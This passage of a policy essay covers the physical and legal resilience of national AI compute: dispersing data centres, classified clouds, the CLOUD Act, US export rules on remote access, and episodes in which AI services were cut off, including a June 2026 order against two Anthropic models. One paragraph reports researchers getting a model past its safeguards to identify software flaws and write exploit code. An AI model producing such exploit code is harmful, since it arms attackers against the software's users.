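Her case for battalion servers is weaker on cost. She puts the price of a server at $5 million, including protection, power and cooling, but later uses $3 million for one that coordinates 500 drones. Many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000, so 500 could cost under $500,000, less than a tenth of the higher price. The server would be worth the money only if it survived long enough to direct many waves of drones.

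Large data centres are also still necessary under Kaluderovic's argument, because her first layer depends on them. The argument applies more to using models in combat than to developing them.

### One large site or many small ones

Training favours one large site, while inference can be spread across many, which affects how well each workload survives an attack. Suppose a country has 120,000 H100e and an enemy has an independent 20% chance of destroying each site.

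| | One site of 120,000 H100e | Ten sites of 12,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of losing more than half the compute | 20% | 0.6% |
| Chance of interrupting a training run that needs every chip | 20% | 89% |

Dispersal doesn't reduce the average loss, but it makes a disastrous loss very unlikely. But a training run that uses all ten sites is more fragile, because losing any one of them stops it. It would also be slower, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* notes that the same money often buys a smaller amount of useful computing.

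Spare capacity costs less when compute is spread across many small sites. A country that serves all its users from one site needs a duplicate to keep running if that site is lost, which doubles the compute it has to buy. With ten sites, it can keep running after losing any two by buying 25% more compute than it needs.

In practice, one large attack can hit several sites, as it did in the UAE, so their chances of being hit are not independent. A big site is a more attractive target, but it is easier to surround with air defences. Splitting the work across ten sites requires ten sets of guards, generators and staff with security clearances.

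Small sites also make theft easier, because each one that runs a model needs a full copy of its weights. The draft SL5 standard limits each protected area for weights to a single facility and requires couriers to carry large transfers between these areas on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites impossible. They suggest some kinds of training might work with one exchange of data a day, but call the idea speculative.

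A training site can be far from any battlefield. If couriers regularly take a copy of the unfinished model to another secure location, an attack would destroy chips and delay training, but the work up to the last copy would survive. Inference for troops has to run closer to them and without interruption, so it benefits more from dispersal. A sensible national plan would therefore combine one or two large training sites deep inside the country with many smaller inference sites.

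The UAE appears to be moving towards this arrangement. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, describes changes to the 5 GW campus that G42 is leading near Abu Dhabi. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI, will probably go ahead on the original site with more protection, and the rest will probably be spread across the country. If the full 1 GW powered GB200 servers, the first phase would have about 1.2 million H100e, roughly as much as the world's largest site today. The UAE would therefore still have one cluster big enough for frontier training.

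Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. Facilities for military data could go inside mountains in the north and north-east. Reuters could not determine the cost or the delay. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the project as a possible target and appeared to show its location. A military base can provide guards and air defence, but it also attracts attacks. The risk of attack is small for the data centres planned on bases in Texas and Utah, but serious for the Pentagon's planned regional centres overseas.

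### Government-built sites and commercial clouds

In July 2026, CoreWeave and Leidos, a large defence contractor, announced an alternative to the Pentagon's government-owned AI Arsenal. CoreWeave (2026) says it plans to run its cloud for training and inference inside SCIF-accredited data centres for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Leidos would help with accreditation, design the security, defend the network and adapt the service to each agency's work.

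In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) identifies clearance, not chips, as the main constraint. Leidos has experience with classified systems, so the partnership could avoid many of the mistakes that a commercial cloud company would make alone. It would still face inspections and waits for clearances, and it would need as much electricity as a government site.

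The commercial plan has an advantage in upkeep. CoreWeave has to keep buying new chips and updating its software to compete for other customers, while Stanton says the Pentagon put off maintaining its networks for three decades. But the company could not easily rent idle chips in a SCIF to ordinary customers, so it would probably want a long contract or a high price to cover the risk of chips sitting unused.

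A government site gives the state more control over physical protection. Pentagon officials ask for hardened buildings, while CoreWeave and Leidos mention security controls and continuity but not protection against missiles. Ownership also affects whether a supplier can withdraw the service, even if the building is secure.

Neither option is ready. Congress has not funded the AI Arsenal, and CoreWeave and Leidos have not published locations, capacity or opening dates. Their plan also depends partly on federal spending priorities.

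Combining government and commercial approaches may be better than using either alone. The government could own the land, the hardened building and the power supply, and pay a company to install and replace the chips. Inside the United States, where protecting secrets is a bigger concern than air attack, an existing commercial building with the right accreditation would probably be quicker. The case for a hardened government building is stronger for overseas centres within range of enemy missiles.

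## Who can cut off or compel access to a country's compute

A country that relies on American chips, clouds or models can lose access to them through a decision in Washington or at an American company, even if the data centre is on its own soil. This happened several times in 2025 and 2026, and some of the cut-offs took effect within hours. A ban on new chips works much more slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. Many states can afford protection against sudden cut-offs, but protection against a chip ban would mean making leading AI chips at home, which no country can yet do alone.

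### Five layers of control

Outsiders can stop a country from using compute, or they can force whoever runs it to hand over data.

| Layer | Who can intervene | Main lever | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The host government | Local courts, police and the electricity supply | Hours or days |
| Building and machines | The operator and its home government | Refusing or ending a lease | Days or weeks |
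| Cloud software | The cloud company and its home government | Closing accounts remotely, or court orders for data | Minutes once someone decides |
| Chips | Mainly the US government | Export licences | Months or years |
| Model | The developer and its home government | Terms of use or an export order | Hours |

At the Sines campus in Portugal, the developer Start Campus owns the data centre, the British company Nscale runs the AI servers inside it, and Microsoft uses them. A customer there could be running an American model on American-designed chips. The Portuguese and US governments, Start Campus, Nscale, Microsoft and the model's developer could each interrupt that customer's work without asking the others.

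### The host country and the operator

The host government has the most direct power over a data centre, since its police can enter the building and its courts can give orders to the operator. A digital embassy agreement limits those powers for as long as the host honours it. A state that keeps its compute at home is not exposed to a host government, but it may still depend on a foreign operator.

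Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, lost compute in 2026 because its operator backed out. Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The lease was worth about $7 billion, or about $1.60 an hour for each chip, with roughly 30% up front.

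In early November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) adds that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions.

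Such leases were legal at the time, according to *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa that relays the Financial Times's account. Washington therefore seems to have stopped the lease through informal pressure. Oracle had good reason to listen because the US government is one of its cloud customers. But Chinese officials were pushing Tencent in the same direction, so American pressure may not be the whole explanation.

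As a supplier, Nvidia has similar leverage. According to the same account, Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. A cloud company that refused would risk its place in the queue for new chips.

### The CLOUD Act

American law can also compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not extend to Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

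Under the US CLOUD Act, a provider within American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. If an American prosecutor obtained a warrant for the files of a Microsoft customer stored in Sines, Portugal, Microsoft would have to produce them, even though a British company, Nscale, owns and runs the servers. A warrant addressed to Nscale might produce nothing, because Nscale may have no access to the files.

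Under the US CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order to make a provider hand over data. They use the act for criminal cases, while intelligence agencies have separate powers. A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would break the law of a country that has an agreement under the act. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign such agreements. Where no agreement applies, a provider in the European Union can face conflicting legal duties, because EU data protection law generally does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data without an international agreement.

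Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He said this had never happened.

Encryption gives some protection, because the act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it cannot read. A ministry that keeps its own encryption keys can store files with an American company at fairly low legal risk. Files are harder to protect while a model works on them, because the chip needs them decrypted, and the features that isolate data inside current chips still have gaps.

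The CLOUD Act is a threat to secrecy only. It gives the US government no power to switch a service off.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A cloud company can switch off a customer's service because it manages accounts remotely. Microsoft did this to part of the Israeli military in 2025.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and said its standard terms of service prohibit such use. According to The Decoder, leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, with a smaller amount in Ireland. It is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

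On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. The outside lawyers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirms those findings and adds that the company discussed the suspension with the Israeli defence ministry and let the ministry submit further information.

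The cut-off seems to have done the unit little harm. Military officials said the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*. The rest of the Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services. The unit had 50 days between the Guardian's article and the suspension. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 11 days, so the unit had enough time if it had somewhere to store the data.

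The Decoder, citing the Guardian's sources, reports that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, another American provider. The move would have protected the unit from Microsoft's terms of use but not from American law or a similar decision by Amazon.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced changes to how it oversees employees who have security clearances from foreign governments, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). Many governments require foreign cloud companies to use locally cleared staff because they trust those employees to keep national secrets. Closer supervision from headquarters could make governments less confident in that arrangement.

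### Export rules that follow the chips

American export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. They also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even after another company builds them into a server. Until recently, the US government used these rules mainly to control who received the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, it has also controlled who may use the hardware remotely.

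The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will give such companies a significant amount of compute.
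2. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts renting significant compute to these companies.
3. A data centre that was renting to them before the rule has 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may lose access to future exports.
4. A country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips it can buy.

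The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Four standard racks of Nvidia's GB200s would fall just under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among them. Suppliers must also check who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

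The US government can't switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. The rule works because operators fear losing future chip supplies. An operator that ignored it could keep its machines running for years, but would struggle to replace them with newer ones.

### Who else the rule affects

The rule also affects countries that have no dispute with the United States. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences because the US government thinks buyers there are too likely to divert them. Shipments to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. Amazon could therefore expand in Brazil with less paperwork than a Brazilian company trying to build a sovereign cloud. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those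 to preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A country that designs its own chips can still be cut off, since nearly every designer needs TSMC or another foreign factory. A US rule makes it harder for factories to ship advanced chips for designers that lack US approval. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for designers that have not already gained approval in some countries, including Israel. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

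Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority to control rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. Yet, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now says that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If that is right, Oracle's lease to Tencent was unlawful when they signed it.

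Enforcement is uncertain as well. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also questions whether the Commerce Department will use its new powers, since President Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week after the rule came out. The department has blocked large requests, though. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the bureau returned every application without a decision.

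### The June order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order did not give details of the security concern.

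Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the failure was narrow and that weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

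Some observers argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its first Mythos model as too dangerous for broad release (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to follow a transparent legal process.

The location of the chips made no difference to customers. A German company lost access to Fable 5 whether its requests went to Frankfurt or Virginia, and whether it bought the service from Anthropic or through another American cloud. The damage was probably small, because the model had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8. An organisation that had built its work around a model for a year would have had to change much more.

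The political effect was larger. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards making it normal for foreign services to be cut off. The Next Web (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated over access with the White House, not Anthropic. Contracts offer little protection, since a company that has promised a ministry uninterrupted service must still obey its own government's orders.

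The November rule formally removed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights. This gives foreign customers little assurance, because Anthropic received the June order as a letter that took effect the same day.

### The Pentagon's dependence on one model

The United States has more compute than any other country, but its military became dependent on a single company's model. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Kahn, this also barred defence contractors from using its models for government contracts.

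The government initiated the break and faced no threat to its chips, buildings or networks, but moving the classified work to other models still took more than six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent's September report. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

The Pentagon now uses several developers, which protects it if one company refuses its terms or falls behind. The same policy would help a foreign government less, because OpenAI, Google and xAI are all American and the US government can restrict them all. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at Washington's request in the same month as the order against Anthropic.

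An open-weight model removes this risk, because no developer or government can recall a copy that a country already has. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but a military user may accept that lag in return for guaranteed access. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the copy will gradually become outdated.

### What each kind of sovereign cloud removes

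Companies use "sovereign cloud" for arrangements that give a country very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud that stores data in the country | The need to send data abroad | CLOUD Act, remote shutdown, terms of use and export rules |
| Separate local subsidiary of an American company, with local staff | Much of the parent's day-to-day access | The parent's ownership, and so probably the CLOUD Act, plus software updates and export rules |
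| Local company running American cloud software under licence | Most CLOUD Act exposure and direct remote shutdown | Loss of the licence or updates, and export rules |
| Local company running open-source cloud software | Foreign control of the cloud layer | The local company's own terms, and export rules |
| State-owned, isolated site running open-weight or home-made models | All the fast foreign levers | Export rules on new chips and parts |

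Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany is an example of the second type. France has two examples of the third: Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up to offer Microsoft's services, and S3NS, through which the defence company Thales offers Google's. None of the first four types protects a customer from losing an American model, because the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were.

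France's military comes closest to the last type, with its internal chatbot platform and its classified supercomputer, Asgard. But the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped supply Asgard, and France cannot make replacement chips for it.

A country that owns its data centre would face a slow decline rather than a possible overnight cut-off. If Washington refused it new chip licences, its current models would keep running, but its share of world compute would shrink each year. After about four years, its chips would probably be too old for frontier training, although they could still run smaller models. The government could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier.

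The US government can also influence whom a sovereign cloud serves. For example, Volvo Cars is headquartered in Sweden, but its ultimate parent, Geely, is Chinese. A publicly owned European data centre would therefore probably need US permission to rent Volvo more than about 760 H100 equivalents of compute.

### The price of independence

The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, estimates that technological independence would cost Europe nearly $600 billion over ten years, or about $60 billion a year. The EU plans to put €20 billion (about $23 billion) in total into its AI gigafactories. The estimated yearly cost is only about 7% of what Americans spend on data centres and their equipment each year.

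Spending $600 billion on data centres alone would not make Europe independent. At $26,000 per H100e, it would buy about 23 million H100e, but nearly all the chips would come from American designers and Taiwanese factories. Europe would also need its own leading chip designers, factories and high-bandwidth memory. China has been trying to build such an industry for years, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

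A government can spend far less and still remove the quickest ways for others to cut off or compel access to its compute. At the same price, 20,000 H100e would cost about $520 million. That is more compute than the Pentagon would need if all its staff used a chatbot heavily. A medium-sized European state could buy that much, put it in a secure building and run open-weight models on it. Large numbers of AI agents would need many more chips, so the cost of this protection will rise as armed forces adopt them.

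### Pooling and mutual dependence

European researchers drew opposite lessons from the June order, according to The Decoder. Some want massive joint investment in European AI. Others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

The second group can point to ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips. Washington would have to consider this before cutting Europe off, because a European ban on selling or repairing the machines would eventually hurt American companies. Relying on mutual dependence costs Europe much less than becoming independent, since ASML is already European.

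But the threat is hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate by withholding those. Stopping the machines would also reduce Europe's own chip supply. It would take months or years to hurt the United States, while access to a model can be cut off in an afternoon. The June episode is weak evidence that bargaining works. Brussels held talks with the White House, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the reversal to two weeks of work with Anthropic on Fable 5.

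Pooling is a better answer to sudden cut-offs. Several countries could share the cost of a secure site, its staff and the work of adapting open-weight models, which small states would struggle to afford separately. Each would then depend on its partners instead of an American cloud company. Each could reduce that risk by keeping its own copy of the software, models and essential data, and enough chips to run the most urgent services. The shared site would still need American licences for its next generation of chips, but the partners could negotiate for them together, with ASML on their side.
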